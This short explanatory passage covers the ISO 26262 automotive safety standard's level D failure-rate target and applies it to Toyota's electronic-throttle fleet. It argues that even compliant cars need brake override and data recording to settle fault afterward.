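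Meeting ISO 26262 does not make failure impossible. Its target for level D is fewer than ten dangerous random hardware failures per billion hours of operation. Toyota's cars with electronic throttles run an estimated 6.28 billion hours a year, so a system just within the target could fail dangerously up to about 63 times a year across the fleet. Software faults come from mistakes rather than worn parts, so the standard sets no such number for them and relies on careful engineering. Even a car that fully meets the standard therefore needs a brake override and a record good enough to show afterward whether the driver or the car was at fault.
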